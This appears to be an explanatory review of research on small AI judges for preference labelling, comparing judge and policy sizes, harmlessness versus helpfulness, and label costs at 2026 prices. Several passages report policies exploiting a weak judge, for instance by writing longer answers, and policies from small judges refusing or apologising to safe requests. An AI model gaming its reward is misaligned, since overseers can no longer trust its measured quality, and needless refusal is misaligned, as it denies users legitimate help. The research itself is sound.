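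Another remedy was to first train the student to imitate all the answers in the preference data, good and bad, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, and brought it to 30–40% when combined with stopping training at the ideal point. Burns and colleagues warn that some of those answers came from people or stronger models, which may have given the student extra help.

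Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that better training methods can recover much more. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on a chat dataset. Two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days. Their best method also reached 94% on math and 47% on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents may have found a method that works only for the pair of models they used.

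### Accuracy or written answers?

Tao and Li found almost the opposite of what Burns and colleagues found on preference data. Their policies scored slightly higher when trained on the small judge's labels than when trained on human labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of more than 100%. Tao and Li object to measuring accuracy against noisy human labels, and score the policies' written answers instead.

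Random errors in the human labels can't explain a low PGR, though, because they shrink the difference between any two models' measured accuracies by the same factor, which cancels out of the PGR. For example, true accuracies of 70% for the small model, 72% for the student and 90% for the ceiling give a PGR of 10%. If 15% of the human labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracies are 64.0%, 65.4% and 78.0%, and the PGR is still 10%.

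The objection is stronger if the human errors follow a pattern. If annotators favored long answers, the ceiling model would learn that preference from their labels and score well on the test. A student trained on a small model's labels might learn less of the preference, which would lower its PGR.

The PGR also doesn't show how large the gap was. Afzali and colleagues' trained 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people only 3.2 points more often than their 0.5-billion-parameter one. A student that recovered 10% of that gap would score less than 3 points below one that recovered all of it. On data like this, a small judge's labels might do little harm even if the PGR was low. Tao and Li used similar data, so both groups' results could be right.

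Burns and colleagues also did not train a policy. They say it is an open question whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay accurate when a policy is trained to maximize its scores.

Scoring written answers avoids these problems, but the scorer, like the judge, can be too weak for the policy. For chat answers, Tao and Li's largest policy had 13 billion parameters, while the largest reward model that scored it was built on a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated only policies with up to 7 billion parameters. If human labels had taught the largest policy something that the reward model couldn't recognize, the policies trained on human labels and on the judge's labels would have looked equally good.

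### Larger policies with the same reward model

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used a reward model with 32 billion parameters to train policies with 9 to 200 billion, all from the GLM family and with the same training method. The average gain on three benchmarks, covering math, programming and graduate-level science, fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest.

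The size gap can't be the whole explanation for this, though we would expect the same result if the reward model couldn't distinguish between a large policy's answers. Hou and colleagues also used a reward model with 200 billion parameters, as many as the largest policy had, and the gain still shrank as the policy grew.

Larger policies also have less room to improve. Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged about 32% on the three benchmarks, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. A policy that started at about 71% would remove the same share by gaining 1.9 points. Unless the largest policy started that high, less room to improve explains only part of the decline. A training method that suits a small policy may also not suit a large one. Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model, which might do more damage when the policy is already good.

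On math and programming, the reward model learned from labels that marked each answer right or wrong, so it wasn't a pure preference judge either. The gains might shrink faster or more slowly on tasks where quality is a matter of preference.

For the 9-billion-parameter policy, the researchers also compared reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the policy's average score on five benchmarks, which was 50.7 before training. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

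| Training method | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better every time, by 1.2 to 1.6 points with four answers per prompt and by 0.6 to 0.8 with sixteen. Sampling more answers seems to have partly offset the smaller model's disadvantage. But on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced clearly better policies. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had learned more of the noise in the human preference data.

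The short-story experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also varied the policy's size, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with a 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher ratings. When the judge reasoned first, the largest policy still reached the highest rating, but it peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. A larger policy may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, which would make it more important to stop training at the right time.

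The choice between the two kinds of judge also mattered more for larger policies. The verdict-only judge had a 35-point disadvantage in peak rating for the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, but an advantage of 113 points for the 1.7-billion one, 135 for the 4-billion one and 302 for the 8-billion one. But the largest policy was only twice the judge's size.

### Recent tests with larger gaps

The largest ratio of model size to judge size in work from 2025 and 2026 appears to be about 112 to 1. Afzali and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on labels from a 125-million-parameter judge, and it scored about a point lower than when trained on human labels. But the judge labeled a fixed dataset, so it never had to compare the larger model's own answers.

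The largest recent ratio of trained model to judge size in live training appears to be about 18 to 1. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model called POLAR to train Qwen2.5-32B. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version and tested other reward models, so we can compare the effects of policy size and judge size. The table shows the gain in average score over 20 benchmarks, in points.

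| Reward model | Gain for the 7B policy | Gain for the 32B policy |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR 1.8B | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| POLAR 7B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WorldPM 72B | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The smallest judge improved the 32-billion-parameter policy by 4.1 points, more than a conventional reward model 40 times its size did. The smallest judge's gain was a quarter smaller for the larger policy than for the smaller one, but the 72-billion-parameter judge's gain shrank more, by almost a third. As in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the gain shrank even when the judge was larger than the policy.

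Results from the two POLAR judges give some support to the idea that the size gap between policy and judge matters. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.6 points higher when trained with the larger judge than with the smaller one, and the 32-billion-parameter policy scored 1.9 points higher. But Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of the smaller policy, scored 3.6 points higher with the larger judge. The larger judge's advantage evidently depends on more than policy size, and two policies from one family are too few to show whether the gap matters.

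POLAR also needs less knowledge than an ordinary judge, because it scores how well the policy's answer matches a good reference answer. It is first pretrained to tell whether two answers came from the same model, then trained on human rankings. To test how much the special pretraining and the reference answers helped, Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 policy with different versions of the 1.8-billion-parameter judge. The full version raised the policy's average score by 6.1 points, a version without the special pretraining raised it by 3.0, and a version without either the pretraining or the reference answers raised it by 1.1.

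The reference answers alone don't account for the gains, though. Training Qwen2.5-32B to imitate them raised its average by only 1.3 points, compared with 6.0 for reinforcement learning with the larger POLAR judge.

*RLSR* (2025) hints that large policies need more discerning judges. Its rewards come from text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) rather than preference labels. On two chat benchmarks, smaller policies did better with a light embedding model, while a 32-billion-parameter policy did better with a heavier, more precise one.

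Judge size can also matter when the judge is at least as large as the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model led to the best Arena-Hard scores after a correction for style. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a math competition than the smallest, while programming results differed by less than 1%. With the 7-billion judge, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion judge.

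## Does judge size matter equally for harmlessness and helpfulness?

For judges that are prompted rather than trained on preference labels, size seems to matter at least as much for harmlessness as for helpfulness, and small judges start lower on harmlessness. A weak judge can teach a policy to refuse dangerous requests, but a larger one seems to be needed to keep the policy from refusing safe requests too. Results are mixed for judges trained on preference labels.

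### Which task is easier to judge?

One argument for expecting judge size to matter more for helpfulness than for harmlessness is that judging helpfulness takes more knowledge, which larger models have more of. If someone asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi, and one answer names an app for it while the other declines, the judge only has to recognize the refusal to pick the less harmful answer, and refusals tend to use stock phrases. But if someone asks why a program runs slowly and gets two confident explanations, the judge needs some knowledge of programming to pick the more helpful one.

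The argument assumes that the judge understands the question. When asked "Which answer is less harmful?", a weak model may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful answer. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) suggest in *RLCD* that this is one reason their small judge did so badly on harmlessness.

A model can also have the information needed to recognize harm and fail to use it. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) disabled refusals in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had each model critique and rewrite its own answers to 90 harmful requests. The two Llama-based models removed the most harm. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify any harm, and some of the critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

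With its refusals disabled, Qwen2.5 almost always replied "no" when asked whether a described act was wrong, which put it near chance on that test. It still got 82% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities right. Disabling refusals had damaged the model, so the result may not apply to the normal version, but it shows how much a verdict on harm can depend on the form of the question.

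### Judging by written principles

Anthropic introduced AI preference labels for harmlessness only. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) sampled two answers to each harmful prompt and had a separate judge, the feedback model, choose between them in a multiple-choice question. The question contained the conversation, a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the answers marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge's prompt also included worked examples. The judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) became a soft label.

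This produced 182,831 labeled pairs for harmlessness. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons, and they trained a single reward model on both sets. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same judge could have replaced people in judging helpfulness.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested models with up to 52 billion parameters as judges on 438 pairs of answers that the researchers had ranked, and accuracy rose with size. The trend suggested that models somewhat larger than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. About half of the pairs were new and mostly tested subtle points of harmlessness, such as whether a harmless and useful answer should beat an evasive one. But the full test mixed helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so we can't tell from it which of them depends most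 on size.

Another test, which covered only harm, asked models to classify 254 conversations that people had rated as either extremely harmful or not harmful at all. Yang and colleagues took the results to show that a prompted model needs worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters to beat guessing. That is a lot to need for such clear cases, although these were pretrained models from 2022 that had not been trained to follow instructions.

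Asking the judge to reason step by step raised accuracy significantly, but mainly for the larger models. Averaging over five samples of reasoning raised it a little more. However, the judge usually named its choice while reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues fixed this by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In people's ratings, the resulting policy seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than one trained without the judge's reasoning.

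### Where small prompted judges go wrong

Yang and colleagues tested ordinary AI feedback with judges of two sizes as a baseline for their own method. LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B wrote pairs of answers and labeled them, using Bai and colleagues' principles for harmlessness. Yang and colleagues then trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on the labels. The table shows how often that reward model agreed with human labels, in percent.

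| Source of labels | Harmlessness | Harmlessness, with worked examples | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.6 | 40.6 | 60.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7 | 57.0 | 66.2 |

The larger judge raised agreement by 10 points on harmlessness (16 with worked examples) and by less than 6 on helpfulness. The 7-billion-parameter judge's harmlessness labels were worse than random ones. The reward model trained on them agreed with people 35.6% of the time, so reversing all its verdicts would have raised agreement to 64.4%.

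Besides the effect of the word "harmful", Yang and colleagues point out that several of the principles also ask for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. The human labels may also be part of the problem. Bai and colleagues say that crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers when labeling harmlessness data in this period. A judge that preferred a thoughtful reply to a flat refusal would disagree with those labels, and a larger judge wouldn't necessarily agree with them more often.

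Judges that had already been trained as chat assistants did much better. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives two kinds of failure, in percent. Position bias combines the judge's bias toward the first answer with its bias toward the second. A verdict is unusable if a program couldn't extract a choice from it.

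| Judge | Harmlessness: position bias | Harmlessness: unusable verdicts | Helpfulness: position bias | Helpfulness: unusable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 77.9 | 22.5 | 86.6 | 13.8 |
| 13B | 52.7 | 18.2 | 59.6 | 0.7 |
| 70B | 37.4 | 0.6 | 46.8 | 0.1 |

Position bias was lower on harmlessness at every size, which fits the idea that harmful answers are easier to tell apart. But the 13-billion-parameter judge failed to give a usable verdict on 18% of harmlessness pairs, compared with under 1% of helpfulness pairs. Bao and colleagues say this can happen when a judge finds both answers unacceptable. The Llama-3 judges in He and colleagues' study had the same problem because of their safety training, so training that makes a model safer can also make it harder to use as a judge of harm.

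To address this, Bao and colleagues had the judge first answer the user's question itself, then criticize both candidates using its own answer as a reference, and choose the one that was best for humanity. They repeated this with the candidates in both orders and took a majority vote. Answering first cut the smallest judge's position bias on harmlessness from 77.9% to 47.3%, but hardly changed its share of unusable verdicts.

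They then trained reward models on the labels and tested the models against human preferences. The table shows the results, in percent, for their method and for ordinary AI feedback.

| Labeling method | Harmlessness, 13B judge | Harmlessness, 70B judge | Helpfulness, 13B judge | Helpfulness, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI feedback | 76.8 | 82.7 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
| Self-reference | 80.6 | 84.7 | 77.5 | 81.1 |

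The larger judge improved accuracy more on harmlessness than on helpfulness with all five methods that Bao and colleagues tried. The average gain was 5.5 points on harmlessness and 2.5 on helpfulness. Using the better method, self-reference, made up for some of the smaller judge's disadvantage. On harmlessness, the 13-billion-parameter judge with self-reference came within 2.1 points of the 70-billion-parameter judge with ordinary AI feedback, and on helpfulness it came within 0.7.

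Bao and colleagues report reward model accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter judge only on helpfulness. It was 67.8%, compared with 75.9% for the 13-billion judge and 81.1% for the 70-billion judge in the same test. Part of this rise may come from the amount of data, because they discarded pairs on which the votes were too close, which left 17,399 pairs from the smallest judge and 30,265 from the largest. The largest judge also favored longer answers more strongly. The answers it preferred were on average 99 tokens longer than those it rejected, compared with 38 for the smallest judge.

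### Does the weakness reach the policy?

Bao and colleagues don't compare policies trained with judges of different sizes. Yang and colleagues don't do so directly either, but their results allow an estimate. In their own method, RLCD, one prompt asks a model for, say, a harmless answer and another asks for a harmful one, and the first answer automatically counts as preferred. GPT-4 compared the RLCD policy with the untrained LLaMA-7B and with a policy trained on ordinary AI feedback. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two score gaps gives the missing comparison, between the AI-feedback policy and the untrained model. For harmlessness with the 7-billion-parameter judge, it is

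log(0.828 / 0.172) − log(0.848 / 0.152) = 1.57 − 1.72 = −0.15

which corresponds to a win rate of 46%. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task and judge | RLCD over untrained model | RLCD over AI feedback | AI feedback over untrained model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 82.8 | 84.8 | 46 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 78.9 | 60.3 | 71 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 90.7 | 85.4 | 63 |
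| Helpfulness, 30B | 81.3 | 47.8 | 83 |

By this rough estimate, labels from the smaller judge made the policy more helpful but not more harmless. Switching to the larger judge raised the policy's score by about 1.05 on the Bradley-Terry scale for both tasks. Human ratings of 200 examples per comparison show the same pattern.

The larger model also wrote the answers it labeled, so the gain may not come from better judging alone. To test the labels separately, Yang and colleagues kept the RLCD answers but had the judge relabel them. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on RLCD's automatic labels to the one trained on the judge's labels 86.0% of the time on harmlessness and 86.3% on helpfulness. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 54.6% and 47.3%. On these pairs, the small judge was about equally bad at both tasks, which weakens the case that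 small judges have particular trouble with harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues also found that the policy trained on the larger judge's preferences was reasonably good at avoiding harm, even though its reward model matched human harmlessness labels less than half the time.

### Harmless, or just unhelpful?

The best-known result in favor of AI labels for harmlessness comes from Lee and colleagues. People rated 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. After correcting for answer length, the rates for the two trained policies were 91% and 78%. On helpfulness, policies trained on AI and human labels did about equally well, with win rates of 63% and 64% over the SFT model.

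PaLM 2 L produced all the AI labels in that comparison. Lee and colleagues didn't test PaLM 2 XS as a judge of harmlessness, so the result isn't evidence about small judges. Closer agreement with people doesn't explain the result, because the reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human harmlessness labels 69.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels.

Some of the 12-point lead could come from more frequent refusals. Raters marked each answer as harmless or harmful on its own, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank, so an empty refusal counted as a full success. Lee and colleagues don't report how useful the harmless answers were, so their results don't rule this out.

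In Yang and colleagues' tests, worked examples raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's reward model to 57.0% agreement on harmlessness, the highest of any they tested. The policy trained with it answered all sorts of messages by apologizing and offering to ask some questions, even when a user merely mentioned having flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta. GPT-4 rated this policy more harmless than the RLCD policy 57.9% of the time, but more helpful only 43.1%.

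A test at OpenAI measured both sides of the problem while varying the size of the judge. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke good behavior down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". During training, a judge estimated the probability that each statement was true of a new answer. The reward was

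helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true)

where the helpfulness score came from a separate reward model. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on example answers that they had generated to be good or bad in known ways.

Judges of four increasing sizes classified statements correctly 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% of the time on answers that the researchers had labeled by hand. But the trained policies were about equally safe regardless of judge size. Policies trained with the smallest judges mostly learned to refuse, while those trained with larger judges refused safe requests less often.

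This fits both sides of the original argument. Encouraging refusals takes little skill, so a small judge can make a policy safe. It is harder to tell a dangerous request from a safe one that mentions the same subject, and mistakes there make the policy less helpful. A developer who measured only harmful answers would have concluded that judge size made no difference.

Mu and colleagues also chose a judge trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at labeling forbidden content. That may have avoided the unusable verdicts that Bao and colleagues got from safety-trained chat models.

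A large judge doesn't remove the tension between harmlessness and helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long could become overly harsh or add stock reassurances to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers seemed to help.

### Constitutional training with a small model

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated Anthropic's method with Llama 3 8B, which is about a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest model. The small model criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers, then trained on the rewrites with SFT and on about 5,000 pairs of its own answers with DPO. The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, while the average score on a chat benchmark fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the drop in chat score came in the second turn of the conversations.

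The trained model also tended to repeat polite closing sentences. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers, and concluded that small models may be unable to improve themselves. But Zhang tested only one size, and the problem began in SFT, before any judge had compared two answers. The preference labels came from GPT-4o, so the experiment shows that a small policy can learn harmlessness from a large judge, but not whether an 8-billion-parameter judge could have supplied the labels.

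### Is there a separate size threshold for each task?

Results from trained judges suggest that whether size matters equally for harmlessness and helpfulness depends on the range of sizes. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports RewardBench 2 scores for Qwen3 reward models trained with DPO. Guessing usually scores 25% on this benchmark.

| Reward model size | Safety | Factual accuracy |
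|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| 1.7B | 52.4 | 46.5 |
| 8B | 66.0 | 49.1 |

Over this range, the safety score rose by 34 points and the factual score by 11. Above it, size may help factual judging more than safety judging. When Malik and colleagues increased their reward models from 8 to 70 billion parameters, the models got better at spotting factual errors and slightly worse on safety. Safety judging may reach its limit at a smaller size. With better training data, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge built on Qwen3 scored 94.0 on safety, compared with 79.9 on factual accuracy.

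Other comparisons don't show the same split. Afzali and colleagues' trained judges agreed with people almost equally often on the two tasks at every size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. He and colleagues tested prompted judges that scored each answer separately. The larger Qwen2 model scored 12 points higher than the smaller one on harmlessness and 1 point higher on helpfulness, while the larger Mistral scored 2 points higher on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests judges on the actions of AI agents that work with images, found that stronger models were better at judging perception and planning but not always better at judging safety.

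The evidence doesn't support a fixed minimum size for either task. With the original LLaMA models, 7 billion parameters were enough to beat guessing on helpfulness, but harmlessness took 30 billion parameters and worked examples. In He and colleagues' scoring test, however, the slightly later Mistral 7B, which is the same size as the smaller LLaMA, agreed with people on roughly 70% of pairs for both tasks.

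## What does a preference label cost, and what quality does it buy?

In late 2026, a preference label costs about two cents from one of the best AI models and a tiny fraction of a cent from a small one. The best-known estimate for a human label is 67 cents. For a fixed dataset, even an expensive judge is therefore cheap compared with people, and choosing a small one saves little. A small judge saves much more when training requires a million calls to it, or when a developer already has the human labels needed to train it.

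### The 2023 estimate

Lee and colleagues compared the two costs using prices from September 2023. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. To label a pair of summaries, a judge read an average of 830 tokens (the instructions, the post and both summaries) and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. It did this twice, once for each order of the summaries:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

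For the human label, they used Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. The post and the two summaries came to 304 words:

304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

GPT-4's label was therefore about twelve times cheaper. Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the cost of setting up AI labeling. It also counts only one reading of the prompt for each order in which the responses are shown, although in their method the judge reads the prompt again, with its own reasoning attached, before choosing. Including that second reading would raise GPT-4's price to about $0.11. The estimate uses GPT-4's price, but the judge in their experiments was PaLM 2.

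The human price of $0.67 covers one person reading each pair once. At 240 words a minute, reading 304 words takes 76 seconds, so the price works out to about $32 an hour, including Google's share. A specialist who charged $100 an hour and spent ten minutes checking the facts in two answers would cost about $17 per label, or 25 times as much. That more careful work may be worth paying for, since Liu and colleagues' annotators improved a reward model far more when they had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants.

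### The same label at 2026 prices

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top general model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). With Lee and colleagues' token counts, a label from either model costs

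2 × (830 × $8 + 61 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.018

The cheapest current models from the two companies are Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI prices the same as Haiku, at $0.10 and $0.50:

2 × (830 × $0.10 + 61 × $0.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.00023

The cost of running a small judge on rented hardware depends on the hardware's price and speed. Reading one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Suppose a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and does 100 trillion useful operations a second. A fine-tuned judge needs no instructions, but it reads the post once with each summary, or about 800 tokens in all. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, that takes

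2 × 7 billion × 800 / 100 trillion = 0.11 seconds

and costs $0.00006. A judge with 125 million parameters would cost about a millionth of a dollar per label, or somewhat more in practice, because such a small model rarely keeps the processor busy.

| Source of labels | Price per label | Price of 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | $0.67 | $67,000 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.057 | $5,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.018 | $1,800 |
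| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0045 | $450 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.00023 | $23 |
| Self-hosted judge, 7 billion parameters | $0.00006 | $6 |
| Self-hosted judge, 125 million parameters | $0.000001 | $0.11 |

Developers pay less if they can wait for results. Anthropic halves its prices for work submitted in batches, and OpenAI takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight.

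Tokenization also raises the price, and reasoning raises it more. Anthropic warns that its newer models may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than its older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists settings from low to maximum effort, with no option to turn reasoning off, so 61 tokens of output may be too few for a current frontier judge. At 982 tokens per reading, the average for the high-effort judge in the Meta and Yale experiments, a Fable 5.2 label would cost $0.09, more than a GPT-4 label did in 2023. A Haiku 5.5 label would cost $0.001.

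The price of the best judge has fallen only about threefold since 2023, while the cheapest API judge costs about 250 times less than GPT-4 did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, helps explain the difference. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Developers who always buy the newest judge keep paying that premium, which they could avoid by accepting last year's quality.

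If prices kept falling 13-fold a year and the trend applied to judging, a label that costs 1.8 cents now would cost about 0.14 cents in a year from a model of the same ability. But the study's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, not agreement with people's preferences. Self-hosted judges are improving too. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics processor are at most about a year behind the frontier.

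### The fixed cost of a fine-tuned judge

The last two rows of the table leave out most of what a fine-tuned judge costs, because someone has to supply its training labels. Afzali and colleagues give the example of a judge trained on 34,000 human labels, 20% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. At $0.67 each, those labels would cost about $22,800. GPT-4 could have labeled all 170,000 pairs in the dataset for about $9,700 at 2023 prices, so the tiny judge would have been more than twice as expensive. (The $0.67 is for a pair of summaries, and a pair of conversations may be longer or shorter.)

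Computing costs very little by comparison. Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it. Under the same hardware assumptions, training a judge for five passes over 34,000 pairs would cost less than $1 if it has 125 million parameters and about $32 if it has 7 billion.

The comparison reverses if the human labels already exist, as they did for both Afzali and colleagues and Tao and Li, because the judge then costs a few dollars plus an engineer's time. It can also reverse if the judge needs fewer labels. In Tao and Li's tests, a judge trained on one sixteenth of the data produced a policy almost as good as one trained on human labels. One sixteenth of 170,000 labels is 10,625, which would cost about $7,100, less than the $9,700 for GPT-4. But at current prices the prompted judge is cheaper again, because Claude Fable 5.2 could label the whole dataset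 for about $3,100 and Haiku 5.5 could do it for $39, the price of 58 human labels.

A fine-tuned judge pays for itself only if it labels enough pairs. The break-even number is

human labels × price of each / (prompted judge's price − small judge's price)

The table shows this number for a judge with 125 million parameters. The smaller set of human labels is the 6,250 that Tao and Li used for their one-sixteenth test.

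| Prompted judge it replaces | After buying 34,000 human labels | After buying 6,250 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 399,000 pairs | 73,000 pairs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.3 million pairs | 231,000 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 101 million pairs | 18.5 million pairs |

Afzali and colleagues argue that a developer can reuse the same judge, which spreads the cost over more pairs. But policies improve, and a judge trained on one generation of answers may not be reliable on the next. Few developers would label 100 million pairs before the judge became unreliable. The calculation also assumes that the human labels are useful only for training the judge, although a developer could train the policy on them too.

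Having a large model label the training data is a cheaper way to train a small judge. At Fable 5.2's price, 34,000 labels cost about $620 instead of $22,800, and the small judge would pay for itself after labeling another 34,000 pairs in Fable 5.2's place. Afzali and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, in which a 125-million-parameter judge learned from GPT-4's preferences, suggests that this method can work, though the small judge would also learn the larger model's biases.

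OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users, so most developers who want a fine-tuned judge will have to start from an open model.

### How much quality does a dollar buy?

The formula for random errors gives a way to compare cheap, inaccurate labels with expensive, accurate ones. For a judge with an agreement rate of a, the price of the equivalent of one correct label is

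price per label / (2a − 1)²

A PaLM 2 XS label is therefore a better buy than a PaLM 2 L label only if it costs less than about a fifth as much. A PaLM 2 S label has to cost less than about 72% as much as an L label.

Some other judges have both a price and an agreement rate on summaries, although the agreement rates come from different tests. GPT-4's rate comes from He and colleagues, and the rates for the two trained Qwen2.5 judges come from Afzali and colleagues. The trained judges' prices exclude the cost of their training labels.

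| Source of labels | Agreement rate | Labels to replace one correct label | Price of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 100% by definition | 1 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 76.1% | 3.7 | $0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 62.9% | 15 | $0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, trained | 60.7% | 22 | $0.0001 |

By this measure, the least accurate judge is by far the best value for money, because its labels are worth less than a fifth as much as GPT-4's but cost thousands of times less.

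The same is true at current API prices. Suppose Fable 5.2 agrees with people 80% of the time. Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much, so it would be the better buy at any agreement rate above 53%. Sonnet 5.5 costs a quarter as much and would need to agree more than 65% of the time. If labels were the only cost and all errors were random, a frontier judge would almost never be worth its price.

### What the rule leaves out

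One problem is that a label is useless without a pair to put it on. Someone has to generate two answers and then train the policy on them, and these costs are the same whichever judge is used. If they come to g per pair, the cheap judge is the better buy only when

(cheap price + g) / (expensive price + g) < (cheap signal / expensive signal)²

where a judge's signal is 2a − 1. As g grows, the left side approaches 1, and the cheap judge has to be nearly as accurate as the expensive one.

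If an 8-billion-parameter policy writes two answers of 500 tokens each, g is about $0.0015, including DPO training. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, g is about $0.013. Both estimates assume that a policy writes at a tenth of the speed at which it reads, because it generates tokens one at a time. If the developer instead buys both answers from Fable 5.2, the output alone costs $0.04. The table shows how accurate Haiku 5.5 would have to be to beat a Fable 5.2 judge with an 80% agreement rate.

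| Source of the answers | Other costs per pair | Agreement rate Haiku 5.5 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset, ignoring training | $0 | 53% |
| 8-billion-parameter policy | $0.0015 | 59% |
| 70-billion-parameter policy | $0.013 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.04 | 75% |

A developer training a large policy, or one who pays for good answers, therefore has more reason to pay for a good judge.

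The rule also assumes that a developer can always make up for weak labels by labeling more pairs, but good prompts from real users are limited. Sampling more answers to the same prompts helps less, because the extra pairs are similar to the ones already labeled. If a developer has only 100,000 pairs, the money saved by using a cheap judge can't be spent on labeling more pairs. If the cheap judge agrees with people 70% of the time and the expensive one 80%, their labels are worth 16,000 and 36,000 correct labels. Switching from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2 would then add the equivalent of 20,000 correct labels for about $1,800, or 9 cents each, far less than people would charge.

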